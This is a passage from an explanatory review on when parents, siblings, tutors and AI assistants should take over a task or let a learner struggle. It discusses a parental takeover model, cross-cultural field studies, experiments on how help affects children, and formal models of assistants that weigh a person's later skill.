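All three effects are in the direction the model implies. The units are not stated, but a coefficient of 0.47 per second would be enormous, so the researchers probably measured difficulty and capability in standard deviations. If so, and if they used a logistic model, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of a takeover were about 60% higher when a step was one standard deviation harder and about 65% lower when a parent was one standard deviation more confident.

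The effects of difficulty and of the note about learning also depended on how skilled parents thought their child was. Parents who thought their child was not very skilled took over much more on harder steps (a coefficient of 0.89) and much less if they had read the note (−0.83). Among parents with a high opinion of their child's skill, neither difficulty (0.12) nor the note (−0.08) made a reliable difference. The statistical evidence is stronger for difficulty (p = 0.005) than for the note (p = 0.064). The interval the paper reports for the note does not contain the estimate and is identical to the interval for difficulty, presumably because of a copying error.

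The waiting rule explains this pattern. A confident parent's estimate is so far above the threshold that a harder strap or a bigger reward doesn't change her decision. The note can change what a parent does only if her estimate is low enough to be near the threshold.

The experimenters controlled only one of the three factors, the note, so it is the only one that the study shows to be a cause. *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (Shachnai, Asaba, Hu and Leonard, 2025) had already reported the note's effect from the same sessions, so the two papers are not independent evidence about it. The earlier paper also found that parents take over more on practical tasks such as dressing than on academic ones, which they value more. In the model's terms, parents see little premium in a child dressing himself until someone points it out.

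Parents who read that dressing teaches self-confidence may also have concluded that the experimenter expected them not to help. The control note gave parents no reason to think this. The cover story should have reduced this pressure but can't have removed it.

Parents' confidence in their children is harder to interpret because they filled in the questionnaire after the session. A mother who has just fastened eight of the 11 pieces may rate her child as less capable because she saw him fail, or to justify taking over. Either would produce a strong link between low ratings and takeovers, even if her earlier beliefs had no influence on what she did. Asking before the session would have ensured that the ratings came before any takeovers, but it might also have made parents think about how much to help.

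The researchers excluded another 26 pairs, ten of them because the child stopped midway. They had specified their exclusions in advance, so there is no reason to suspect that they picked convenient families. But the model assumes that children never give up, and these ten did. If children were more likely to quit when a parent stood back, then waiting carried a risk that the model leaves out and that can't be measured from the remaining data.

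### What the fitted numbers imply

To predict takeovers, Shachnai and colleagues set the child's true chance of success at each second to one divided by the average time for that step in seconds, so a 25-second step had a chance of 1 in 25. In their model, a parent who gave the top rating of 5 began with this estimate, one who gave a 4 began with its square, 1 in 625, one who gave a 3 with its cube, and so on. They fixed the reward for taking over at 0 and for the child's success at 1. They chose the other two values to fit the data: a penalty of 0.001 for each second of waiting, and an extra reward of 20 for the child's success if the parent had read the note about learning.

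Under the waiting rule, these values give a threshold of 1 in 1,000 for the control group and 1 in 21,000 for the Learning group. The table shows the resulting prediction of whether a parent would wait or step in within the first second.

| Parent's rating of the child | 15-second step | 25-second step | 40-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both groups wait | Both groups wait | Both groups wait |
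| 4 | Both groups wait | Both groups wait | Only the Learning group waits |
| 3 | Only the Learning group waits | Only the Learning group waits | Neither group waits |
| 2 | Neither group waits | Neither group waits | Neither group waits |

In the model, as in the sessions, confident parents wait regardless of the step or what they have read, while less confident parents respond to both. But the model also predicts that the least confident parents respond to neither, because they always take over at once. The researchers' regression could not have detected an effect that is largest at intermediate confidence, because it assumes that the note's influence changes steadily with confidence.

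The numbers behind the table are hard to believe as descriptions of what parents think. In the model, a mother who rates her child 3 out of 5 thinks he has a 1 in 15,625 chance each second of finishing a step that takes children about 25 seconds. At that rate he would need more than four hours on average. The fitted rewards are just as odd, since they imply that a control parent would wait nearly 17 minutes for one piece of hockey gear if she were sure that the child would eventually succeed, and that a parent who had read the note would wait almost six hours.

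These two oddities probably have a common cause. On a 21-second step, one point on the confidence scale changes a parent's starting estimate by a factor of 21. The note also multiplies the reward for the child's success by 21, from 1 to 1 + 20. In the fitted model, reading the note therefore has the same effect on such a step as rating the child one point higher. The reward has to be that large because the confidence scale is so steep. A less steep scale would probably have produced a smaller reward, so the 20 does not measure how much these parents value learning.

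The steep scale also rules out parents who overestimate their child. The most confident parents are exactly right about him, and everyone else underestimates him. So no parent in the model waits too long because she expects more than her child can do.

Shachnai and colleagues show how well the model fits mainly with graphs of takeover rates, beside the same graphs for simpler models. A model without parents' beliefs about skill necessarily predicts no effect of skill, and one without difficulty predicts no effect of difficulty, so these comparisons are little evidence that parents calculate anything. The fourth comparison is more useful. A model in which parents step in at random, with no beliefs or rewards, also produces more takeovers on harder steps, presumably because those steps take longer and leave more time to step in. The effect of difficulty is therefore weak evidence that parents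 weigh costs and rewards. The effect of the note is better evidence, because a parent who stepped in at random would not have responded to it.

The paper does not test the model's most distinctive prediction, which is after which failure a parent should step in. The researchers compared only whether the parent completed a step. Since they could watch the dressing, they might also have timed how long each parent waited. They would then need to decide what counts as a failure. In the model, every second without success lowers the parent's estimate, even if the child has just threaded half the strap through its buckle, which a real parent would take as a good sign.

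### Learning while failing

In this model, the child's skill is fixed for the whole episode, and learning counts only as part of the reward for success. A mother who lets her son struggle for a minute and then opens the box has therefore gained nothing by waiting. Her only reason to stand back is the chance that he will succeed in the next few seconds.

In many tasks, though, a learner can use a failure to work out what to try next. Suppose that the puzzle box has four catches, only one of which opens it, and that the boy tries each of them once. His chance of success is 1 in 4 on the first try, 1 in 3 on the second and 1 in 2 on the third, and he is certain to succeed on the fourth. A mother who follows the takeover model, with α at 1 and β at 3, also starts at 1 in 4. But after one failure her estimate falls to 1 in 5, while his real chance rises to 1 in 3. With the numbers from the first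 table, where the threshold was 0.225, she would then take over and receive 6. If she had let him continue, he would have needed two more tries on average, and she would have received 10 − 1.8 = 8.2.

If she could tell that he was working through the catches in order, a better model would have her estimate rise with each failure, but the original model would be about right if he kept pressing the same catch. The choice of model therefore depends largely on whether a parent can tell a child who is searching from one who is stuck, which neither the modelling nor the hockey clothes study tested.

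The model also leaves out teaching. The parent can only let the child continue or take over and finish the job, although most parents would also point at the right catch or say "try the other side". In the puzzle-box example, letting the boy try once and then teaching him did better than teaching him at once when discovery was worth a lot, but a parent in the takeover model can't choose that plan. The data don't capture teaching either, because the researchers counted the steps that parents completed. A father who talked his daughter through fastening a strap counts the same as one who silently watched her fasten it.

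Still, the takeover model lets the parent keep reconsidering whether to stand back, using what she has just seen. In the learner-utility model, the teacher decides only once which toy to leave for the learner to explore, and the learner's chance of working it out is known. The takeover model's waiting rule isn't specific to parents, so it could in principle guide anyone who watches another person struggle, including an AI assistant.

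### Children who teach other children

Parents at an American museum are unusual helpers. The median family income in the hockey study was $175,000, and parents averaged nearly 17 years of education. In much of the world, the person next to a struggling toddler is more often a sister or a cousin. Observations of these young relatives also provide evidence on unprompted teaching, which the teaching experiments lack because an adult had always asked the child to teach.

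Maynard (2002), in *Cultural Teaching*, videotaped 72 Maya children aged 3 to 11 looking after their two-year-old siblings. During play, the older children taught the toddlers everyday tasks such as washing and cooking. By age four, children were starting these lessons themselves. By eight, they were highly skilled teachers who combined talk with demonstration, explained things, commented on what the toddler did and guided the toddler's body.

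Rabain-Jamin, Maynard and Greenfield (2003), in *Implications of Sibling Caregiving for Sibling Relations and Teaching Interactions*, transcribed episodes from Zinacantec Maya families in Mexico and Wolof families in Senegal. In one Maya episode, nine-year-old Rosy put a bucket containing a piece of clothing between four-year-old Esteban and two-year-old Patricia and told them to wash. Patricia did not respond when Esteban told her that they should wash, but less than a minute later she looked at what he was doing and copied it. The Wolof toddlers likewise learned more by copying a child slightly older than themselves than by following instructions from the oldest child.

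The takeover model offers a possible reason why nobody took over the washing from Patricia. It was pretend washing, so having someone finish it was worth almost nothing (a tiny r_takeover), and nobody was in a hurry (a tiny r_c). Under these conditions, the model has the helper let the learner continue almost indefinitely. A family that needed clean clothes by the evening might have handled Patricia differently, but the researchers deliberately chose episodes of play, so we can't tell from their study.

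The siblings also had reasons that had little to do with the toddler's learning. Zinacantec parents charge older children with keeping the younger ones happy, and the older children face consequences if they fail, so a crying toddler gives them a strong reason to take over rather than wait. Age and sex mattered as well. Esteban, playing alone with Patricia, ordered her to bring him things, and Rabain-Jamin and colleagues think that he cared at least as much about getting his way with a girl as about helping her learn. In a Wolof family, a five-year-old boy took a spinning top from his 22-month-old sister and used it to "grind millet". An observer who counted takeovers without considering whose purpose they served might have counted this one as help.

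Those episodes show how children teach but not how often. Lew-Levy, Kissler and colleagues (2020), in *Who teaches children to forage?*, measured the frequency of teaching among two groups of hunter-gatherers, the Hadza of Tanzania and the BaYaka of the Republic of Congo. A researcher and a field assistant followed each of 73 children aged 3 to 18 for up to four hours in a day, alternately watching for 30 seconds and recording for 30. They counted an act as teaching if someone changed their behaviour to help another person learn, the change was more than a by-product of doing something else, and there was some sensitivity between teacher and learner. This covered correcting, demonstrating and assigning a task.

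| | Hadza | BaYaka |
|---|---|---|
| Children followed | 35 | 38 |
| Share of observations with an adult in range | 57% | 69% |
| Share of time in which the child gave or received teaching in subsistence skills | 14% | 11% |
| Share of this teaching that took place between an adult and a child | 23% | 27% |

About three quarters of the teaching was therefore between children, although adults were nearby more than half of the time. *Where innovations flourish*, a review, lists similar reports of children learning from and with one another in nine other societies. Adults are not necessarily reluctant to teach, however. In the statistical model of Lew-Levy and colleagues, the likelihood that a person teaches a given child rises with the person's age until about 30, so a child was more likely to learn from a particular young adult than from a particular ten-year-old. The researchers advise caution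 about such estimates because the data were sparse.

They suggest that teaching declines after 30 because parents by then have children old enough to teach the younger ones. The takeover model has only two people, so it can't represent a mother who leaves the task to her eldest daughter instead of waiting or taking over. This may be the usual case in large families.

### Culture and the inputs to the decision

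Shachnai and colleagues propose that culture affects the inputs to a parent's decision to take over, but that parents everywhere make the decision in the same way. In their account, where parents feel great pressure for their children to succeed, failure seems worse and they step in sooner. Where children carry real responsibilities, parents see more reward in a child solving a problem alone.

Some of the field evidence fits the model. *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers* reports that Hadza adults don't see themselves as children's main teachers and instead encourage them to learn by foraging. The adults make small working bows and digging sticks for the children, who regularly produce 25–50% of the calories they need each day. A tool of the right size raises a child's chance of success, and the food makes success valuable, so the waiting rule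 would predict that these parents stand back. BaYaka parents also make small tools, but these are less likely to work, and the parents regard teaching as an important duty. Lew-Levy and colleagues also found that older BaYaka children learned more from adults than younger ones did, but they did not find this pattern among the Hadza.

*Teaching through collaboration* gives the model mixed support. It compares caregivers in the United States and Vanuatu, a country in the South Pacific, and finds that both groups adjusted their help to the difficulty of the task and the child's age, as one would expect if they were weighing the same things. But their teaching styles differed, and some caregivers split the work with the child according to how hard each part was. A model in which parents can only wait or take over leaves out this option, whatever costs and rewards it assigns.

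The anthropologist David Lancy would object more fundamentally. In *Teaching*, he argues that teaching as people in rich countries understand it is very rare in other societies and in history, and that children mostly learn by watching, imitating, playing and helping. He reports that some parents consider teaching improper or even harmful. But Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, found several kinds of teaching in videotapes of Aka infants in central Africa.

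Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sides define teaching. Lew-Levy and colleagues quote an earlier definition by Lancy that restricts teaching to instruction "by dedicated adults", which rules out siblings. Under Lew-Levy and colleagues' own definition, handing a child a task can be teaching. Both sides could accept that a Hadza girl learns to dig tubers mainly from other children, with few explanations, and still disagree about whether a cousin who corrects her grip is teaching her.

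If modellers can treat any custom or belief, such as the belief that teaching is harmful, as a cost or a reward after the fact, no evidence could disprove the claim that culture changes only the inputs. To test it, researchers would have to measure the inputs separately, for example by asking parents beforehand how likely the child is to succeed and how much they mind waiting. They would then use one rule, without refitting it, to predict takeovers in a second society. Shachnai and colleagues' study doesn't provide this test, because they estimated both free parameters from the same 60 families whose behaviour they were explaining. The field studies don't provide it either, because they recorded teaching but not the times when someone watched a child fail and did nothing.

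Lancy's chapter cites a study showing how much a busy caregiver's response depends on the situation. Göncü and others gave toddlers new toys and invited their caregivers to help them explore. Better-off, educated parents played along, while village caregivers left the toddlers to it and went back to their chores. A busy parent in the takeover model does the opposite and takes over, because she has to wait until the task is done. The village caregivers did not have to wait, since they could work while the toddler explored and nobody needed the toy to do anything by a certain time.

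## Experiments on what help does to the learner

In the takeover model, parents value a child's success more when the child achieves it alone than when the parent finishes the task. Shachnai and colleagues inferred the size of this extra value from parents' behavior, so their estimate shows, at best, what parents believe. To test whether children actually benefit from doing things themselves, psychologists have helped children in different ways, or not at all, and recorded what the children did next.

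### After an adult takes over

Leonard and colleagues reported one such experiment in 2021, with American four- and five-year-olds who were working on puzzles. After a while, an experimenter either finished the puzzles for the child or used hints and questions to teach the child how to do them. Each child then tried to open a wooden box that could not be opened. Children whose puzzles the experimenter had finished gave up on the box sooner than children the experimenter had taught.

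Nobody could open the box, so the time a child spent on it measures how long he thought it was worth trying. If he follows the parent's waiting rule, he stops when his estimated chance of opening the box in the next second falls below the cost of that second divided by what an open box is worth to him. Taking over could have lowered his estimate or made the box seem less worth opening.

The adult's words may also have lowered his estimate. According to *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025), she said "Hmm…this is hard, why don't I just do it for you". A child who has just heard an adult call one task hard may reasonably expect the next one to be hard too. Or he may have expected her to open the box as well, so that giving up early was a sensible way to get it opened, not a sign of discouragement. An experimenter could check this by having a different adult, who had never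 helped him, bring the box.

The comparison also doesn't show whether taking over made the children less persistent or teaching made them more persistent. Anyone deciding whether to stand back needs to know which, and finding out requires a group that gets no help.

### Answers, hints and no help

Sierksma and Brummelman ran three experiments with 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine. The children did six puzzles on a computer, choosing the missing piece of a pattern in each. Whatever they chose, the computer told them that they had got three right and three wrong, and that a researcher would look at their answers and decide whether they needed help. After 30 seconds, each child was told that the researcher thought they needed the correct answer, a hint or no help, though this was in fact decided at random. They then got a seventh puzzle with the answer, a hint or no help, as they had been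 told.

Afterwards the children rated themselves and the task on a six-point scale. The table shows how the ratings differed from those of the group that got no help, pooled over the three experiments, with 95% intervals.

| What children rated | After getting the answer | After getting a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Being good at the puzzles | −0.32 (−0.53 to −0.12) | −0.29 (−0.49 to −0.09) |
| Liking the puzzles | −0.24 (−0.42 to −0.06) | −0.10 (−0.28 to 0.08) |
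| Needing help | +0.81 (0.57 to 1.04) | +0.72 (0.49 to 0.96) |

Ratings of ability had a standard deviation of about one point, so help lowered them by roughly a third of a standard deviation, whichever form it took. In the earlier table comparing hints with answers, the only drawback of a hint was the effort of using it. These results suggest that a hint also lowers the learner's confidence somewhat. If an answer lowers it by the same amount, the choice between the two doesn't change, but both become worse compared with standing back.

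Children disliked getting the answer more than getting a hint. When asked what help they had received, 26% of those given the answer responded incorrectly, compared with 12% of those given a hint and 5% of those given nothing. Most of the children who were given the answer but misreported it said they had received no help. Sierksma and Brummelman suspect that shame was the reason, though they did not measure it.

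The experiments' results differed somewhat, which the pooled figures do not show. Two experiments took place in an Amsterdam science museum, and the other, run over video calls during the pandemic, found almost no effects. The researchers attribute this to the setting, and they may be right. But the museum results also differed somewhat. Getting the answer lowered children's ratings of their ability by 0.59 in the first museum experiment and by 0.28 in the second, with an interval for the second from −0.64 to 0.07.

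The largest effect on behaviour came from the second museum experiment. Children chose four times between a harder puzzle, on which they would make mistakes but learn a lot, and an easier one that would teach them little. Children who got no help chose the harder puzzle about 0.8 more times out of four than those given the answer, and about 0.7 more than those given a hint. Both differences were around 0.6 standard deviations, which is considerable for help with a single puzzle. The video-call experiment used the same measure and found no effect. Neither experiment found a reliable difference in how long children kept trying to solve an impossible puzzle.

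Another problem with the comparison is that the children who got no help heard that a researcher had considered their answers and decided they didn't need it, which is almost praise for a child who thinks he got half of them wrong. Some of the gap may therefore come from a boost to these children rather than harm to the others. A fourth group that went straight to the seventh puzzle, with no researcher judging them, would show how much of the gap the boost explains.

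Helped children also thought they needed more help, which is unsurprising because someone had just told them so. The experiments are good evidence that children are discouraged when an adult judges them to need help. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a hint that a parent drops in passing. Sierksma and Brummelman ask whether help would threaten children less if they had requested it, if it came from another child, or if the whole class received it. They also note that Dutch children learn to value self-reliance, so children elsewhere may react differently.

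One analysis does favour hints. In the second museum experiment, children also rated how smart they felt in general, before and after the puzzles. With the earlier rating taken into account, children given the answer felt less smart than those given no help, by 0.26 points, while those given a hint felt no different from those given no help. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the difference between answers and hints only just reached significance (p = 0.041). In an older American experiment, by Shell and Eisenberg (1996), girls felt less smart and more upset after an answer than after a hint, but boys did not. That experiment had no group without help.

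### Help as a sign of low ability

Sierksma and Brummelman explain their results partly by what children infer from being helped. People tend to offer help without being asked when they think someone is failing for a reason he can't control, such as low ability. A child who knows this and wonders why an adult is helping him may conclude that the adult thinks he lacks ability.

Children make this inference about others before the age of seven. In *When Helping Hurts*, Sierksma and Shutts (2020) showed four- to six-year-olds groups of children who received help and groups who did not. The children thought the helped groups were less smart (n = 44) but not less nice (n = 45). In another experiment (n = 55), they extended the judgement to new group members whom they had never seen receive help. The samples are small, but the niceness result makes it unlikely that children simply thought worse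 of anyone who got help.

The takeover model implies that this inference is often correct. A child who understood the waiting rule would learn from a takeover that his parent's estimate of his chance of success had fallen below her threshold. How much he learns about his ability depends on the threshold, which was 0.225 in the earlier example. If they are late and each second of waiting matters three times as much to her, the threshold rises to 0.675, and she will take over even when she thinks he is quite likely to succeed. He can then infer little about his ability from a takeover, provided he knows that they are late. Parents who explain that they are in a hurry may therefore do less damage than parents who step in silently, but none of these experiments tested this.

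In the first museum experiment, children who got help were as likely as the rest to say that they had tried their best and that they could always learn new things in the puzzles. They seem to have concluded that they were not very good at the task yet but could improve. In the models' terms, help lowered their estimate of their present chance of success but not their estimate of what they could gain by practising.

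### What a lesson leaves undiscovered

A lesson can narrow what a child learns even if he doesn't take it as a comment on his ability. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes with four features. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes hid a mirror. An adult handled the squeaky tube differently in each group, and then each child played for as long as he liked.

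| What the adult did first | Seconds of play | Different actions tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said she would show how the toy worked and made it squeak | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Did the same, then broke off to attend to something else | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Made it squeak as if by accident | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this from a Bayesian model of what a learner should conclude from a helpful teacher. Suppose a boy thinks the toy is equally likely to do one thing or several, and that a teacher who knew of several would show only one of them 10% of the time. When she shows him the squeak and stops, the probability that the toy does nothing else rises from 50% to 91%. An adult who finds the squeak by accident, or is interrupted after showing it, would have shown him one function in either case,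 so the probability stays at 50% and he has good reason to keep exploring.

A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, tested another implication. Teachers choose what to show based on what the pupil already knows, so a child who overhears a lesson should draw the same conclusion as the pupil only if they know about the same amount. Children who overheard the adult teaching another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Children who overheard her teaching their own parent found 1.31. The researchers acknowledge that these children may have paid less attention to a lesson meant for a parent, but they were just as likely to learn about the squeak.

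The puzzle-box example left out this drawback of teaching, but its size can be estimated. Children who were shown no function found about 38% of the three functions other than the squeak. If the squeak was about as easy to find, they would have known roughly 1.5 of the four functions in total. Children taught the squeak found 0.72 of the others, for a total of about 1.7. The gain from the lesson therefore roughly offset the loss, even though the lesson covered only one of the four functions. Children whose lesson was interrupted did best, with about 2.3, because they had learned one function without concluding that it was the only one. A teacher may get the same benefit by saying that there is more to find.

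Children taught by someone who knew all four functions and had time to show them would have learned more functions than any group in the table. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this, and conclude that whether to teach or let the learner explore depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely the learner is to find things alone. They add that a child might discover something nobody has discovered yet, which no teacher can know in advance.

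### When help doesn't come

The children in the Dutch experiments got help without asking for it. In *Young children strategically adapt to unreliable social partners*, Shannon, Conine-Nakano and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when children ask for help and may not get it. They gave four- to six-year-olds a jar of colourful crayons with the lid secretly glued on, and a bell to ring for help. For half the children, the researcher came back and opened the jar. The others heard that she had been too busy and that the crayons now had to go back to their owner, so they had to colour with a single brown crayon. The researchers then repeated the procedure with a bag of paint pens.

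Next the researcher offered each child a choice between an easy puzzle worth one sticker and a hard one worth five. She said that most children needed help with the hard one, and that she would be next door and the child could ring if he got stuck.

In the second of two experiments, 19 of the 30 children who had received help chose the hard puzzle, compared with 10 of the 30 who had not. The Bayes factor was 3.5, which the researchers call weak evidence. In the first experiment, children could see the puzzles and judge the difficulty for themselves, and the Bayes factor was 2.2. The reported counts for that experiment are 22 children with help and 16 without, but the reported odds ratio of 3.14 would require 14 without help, so 16 is probably the number who chose the easy puzzle. Pooling both experiments gave much stronger evidence, a Bayes factor of 26, though the researchers had not planned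 to pool them.

Shannon and colleagues interpret the choice as maximising expected utility. Suppose a child is certain to solve the easy puzzle, has a 10% chance of solving the hard one alone, and is certain to solve it with help. If h is the chance that help comes, the hard puzzle is worth 5 × (0.1 + 0.9h) stickers, and the easy one is worth 1. A child who starts with no idea whether the researcher will come, and updates as the parent does in the takeover model, would put h at 3/4 after two kept promises and at 1/4 after two broken ones. The hard puzzle is then worth about 3.9 stickers after kept promises and 1.6 after broken ones, so a child who cares only about stickers should choose it in both cases. A child who also dislikes effort should choose the easy puzzle if avoiding the extra effort is worth more to him than 2.9 stickers after kept promises, or 0.6 of a sticker after broken ones.

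Disappointment could produce the same result. The children who got no help had also lost the good crayons and the good pens, and children in a bad mood may prefer something easy regardless of what they think of the researcher. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a different adult, whose reliability the child didn't know, offer the puzzles.

Unrequested help made Dutch children choose easier puzzles, while reliable help on request made American children choose harder ones. These results are compatible because the American children expected help with the task they chose, whereas the Dutch children would do theirs alone. Shannon and colleagues warn that children who get used to help may wait for it where it never comes, and miss what they could have worked out for themselves.

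### Struggle before a lesson

The evidence so far does not show that children learn much by struggling alone. In the toy experiment, children who saw no function missed, on average, nearly two of the other three. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, critics of discovery learning have long argued that unguided exploration is inefficient and often fails. Alfieri and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis also found that explicit teaching worked better than unassisted discovery.

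Struggling with problems works better as preparation for a lesson. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in which students learning a new concept either tried to solve problems before the teacher explained the concept or heard the explanation first. Those who tried the problems first did 0.36 standard deviations better (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51), which would put the average student in that group ahead of about 64% of the other group. The advantage was 0.37 to 0.58 standard deviations in studies that closely followed productive failure, Kapur's method of setting problems that students can attempt but will probably get wrong before a teacher explains them.

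Both groups were taught, so the result is about the order of struggle and teaching, and it doesn't support leaving a learner to struggle without a lesson. Kapur told Terada in an Edutopia interview that failure becomes productive when a teacher explains the problem and its solution afterwards. The students were also much older than the children in the other experiments. They ranged from second grade to postgraduate level, according to Tech & Learning's *Study*, and the researchers wrote in Times Higher Education that they had concentrated on secondary school pupils and undergraduates. It is not yet known whether a four-year-old learns more from a lesson on a catch after ten failed attempts.

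Sinha told Tech & Learning that reversing the order achieves about twice what an outstanding teacher adds in a year. This comparison probably makes the method sound better than it is. A year of teaching has to raise scores across a whole syllabus, while these studies looked at the learning of particular concepts, where scores are easier to raise.

Another meta-analysis, *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), pooled 118 comparisons from 33 articles on what students do before a lesson. Supporting students while they tried to solve problems before the lesson made no significant difference to what they learned from it (−0.08 standard deviations, interval −0.20 to 0.04). The interval excludes a large effect in either direction. If a lesson is coming anyway, a helper can perhaps base the decision to give hints on other things, such as whether the learner is getting upset.

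These findings support the plan in which the sister lets her brother try the puzzle box and teaches him if he fails. They also suggest correcting the takeover model, which gives failed attempts no value. Suppose each second of failing prepares the boy for a later lesson, which his mother values at 0.6. Each second of waiting then lowers her utility by 0.3 instead of 0.9, the threshold falls from 0.225 to 0.075, and she takes over after 12 failures instead of three. But the preparation has this value only if someone then teaches him, so it is lost if his mother waits through 12 failures and silently opens the box.

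### From experimental effects to utilities

Experiments have now measured some terms in the models, though not in units of utility. Failing before a lesson raises scores on a later test by about a third of a standard deviation, at least for older students. Preschoolers who were taught one function of a toy discovered, on average, about half a function fewer of the others. Unrequested help lowers children's ratings of their own ability by about 0.3 points on a six-point scale, unless the gap comes from telling the other children that they needed no help. To use any of these values in a model, someone would have to decide how much a test score or a point of confidence is worth compared with a minute of the helper's time, and none of these experiments measured that.

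For the other terms, the evidence shows at most the direction of an effect. Taking over reduces persistence compared with teaching, but the reasons are too unclear to attribute the effect to any particular term in the models. Children avoided harder puzzles after unrequested help in one experiment but not in another, so the direction of that effect is uncertain. The least measured term is the pride of having done something oneself, which the takeover model includes in the reward for success. The closest evidence is that children liked the puzzles 0.24 points less after getting the answer.

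All the experiments that gave children help, or withheld it, measured what the children did or felt in the same session, usually within minutes. The models add up rewards over many later occasions, so applying them requires an estimate of how quickly these effects fade. Suppose that taking over lowers a child's utility by 1 unit the next day, and that the loss then shrinks by a fixed percentage each day. The total loss is 2 if it shrinks by half each day and 20 if it shrinks by 5%. In the puzzle-box example, taking over beat teaching by 4 when the boy would meet the box only once. If teaching caused no such loss, taking over would still be better with a loss of 2 but much worse with a loss of 20.

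Sierksma and Brummelman cite American studies in which children who received more intrusive help at home were less motivated. This correlation could appear even if the help did no lasting harm, because parents in the takeover model step in more often when they think a child is less capable, and such a child may well be less motivated to begin with. To measure lasting effects, researchers would have to randomly assign children to different kinds of help, continue the help for weeks, and test the children after it stopped.

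## Formal models of assistants that count a person's later skill

An AI assistant may help the same person with the same kind of task hundreds of times, so a small effect on her skill in each session can add up. For a long time, most formal models of helpful machines left this effect out. They took the person's ability as given and dealt only with what she wanted.

### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a person and a machine earn the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out an early version, in which the reward depends on parameters, θ, that are hidden from the machine. The machine starts with probabilities for their possible values and revises them as it watches what the person does. Because the two share a reward, she has a reason to show the machine what she wants and it has a reason to learn it, though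 neither behavior is programmed as a goal.

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant for last year's sales figures. The assistant can't tell whether she wants them by month or by region, so it drafts a table by month. When she rearranges the table by region, her correction is evidence about θ, her goal. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies of assistance games mostly used ten or so possible goals and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* used an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

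In all these models the machine learns from the person, and θ never changes. A modeller could also add the person's skill to the game and let it rise with practice. Leaving skill out can make the assistant's best choice quite different.

Suppose the analyst needs a database query, and a correct one is worth 10 to her. If the assistant writes it, she gets 10. If the assistant instead gives her a hint, she reaches the right query with an effort of 3, so she gets 7. The hint also raises her chance of writing a later query alone by 30 percentage points, which makes each later query she has to write without the assistant worth 3 more to her. If there are k of these, the hint is worth 7 + 3k, which is more than 10 whenever k is greater than 1. If the model treats her skill as fixed, the 3k disappears, and the assistant should write the query every time, even if she has an exam on queries next week.

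### Tutors, bumpers and nudges

Designers of tutoring software have faced this trade-off for longer, because a program that solves every problem for a student teaches very little. In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven used the term "assistance dilemma" for a tutor's need to balance giving help against withholding it. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes this problem as central to the dispute between people who favour direct instruction and drill and people who favour discovery. The page proposes estimating the best level of help for a given goal and a given state of the student's knowledge, instead of asking which side is right.

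Tutoring software can let a student fail because the exercise is only for learning, but other software also has to get the job done. Bragg and Brunskill's *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020) introduced learning-compatible performance support, which is help that keeps performance high while the person learns or maintains a skill. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, compares the person's action with the best available one using Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow from each action. If the gap between the two is small, the person's action stands and she sees the result. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the software may substitute the better action, with a probability that rises in proportion to the gap.

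Suppose the threshold is 2 and the probability of a correction above it is a tenth of the gap. When a trainee pilot turns slightly too early, with a gap of 1, the software does not correct her. When she starts a steep dive, with a gap of 8, it corrects her 80% of the time. Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning with high levels of support in several tasks, including a complex flight simulation. However, the method assumes that learners improve as a particular learning algorithm does, and real people may not.

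Bumpers depend on how serious a mistake would be, but a minor mistake may teach nothing. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate which situations are instructive, drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not alone. Their software estimates how well a learner would do from a given situation with and without help. If she would do equally well either way, the situation is too easy or too hard for her. The software then scores several possible courses of action, giving equal weight to how instructive each one is and how well it serves the task, and steers her towards the best. It also gives her more control in instructive situations.

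The gap between aided and unaided performance is a good measure of where to practise only if the help is partial. A driving system that could handle any bend perfectly would produce its largest gap on the bends that were far too hard for the learner, and those are probably not the best places to practise.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half drove laps of a racetrack and half practised parallel parking. In each half, ten people practised with the new method, ten with ordinary shared control in which the software supplied 80% of the input, and ten with no help. The researchers compared how well people drove alone before and after this practice.

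On the racetrack, the new method improved lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control, and its users had about half as many collisions in practice as people who practised alone. But the people who practised alone improved their lap times more than either group. In parking, the new method's advantage was clearest, at more than sevenfold, when drivers started from an angle they had not practised. Each group had ten people, and each session lasted about an hour, so the experiment can't show whether the skill lasted. Shared control at 80% is also a weak baseline, because a learner who supplies a fifth of the steering can hardly tell what effect her own steering had.

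### Advice to someone who is learning

Some assistants can't take over because rules or ethics leave the decision to a person. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that tells a doctor which tests to run before she estimates a patient's risk. The algorithm has the correct weight for each result, but the doctor uses her own weights. Skipping a test adds the square of its correct weight to her expected error, while running it adds the square of the difference between the correct weight and hers. The table shows these errors for one of the paper's examples.

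| Test | Correct weight | Doctor's weight | Error if she skips it | Error if she runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should recommend tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor would overreact to it so badly that she does better without it.

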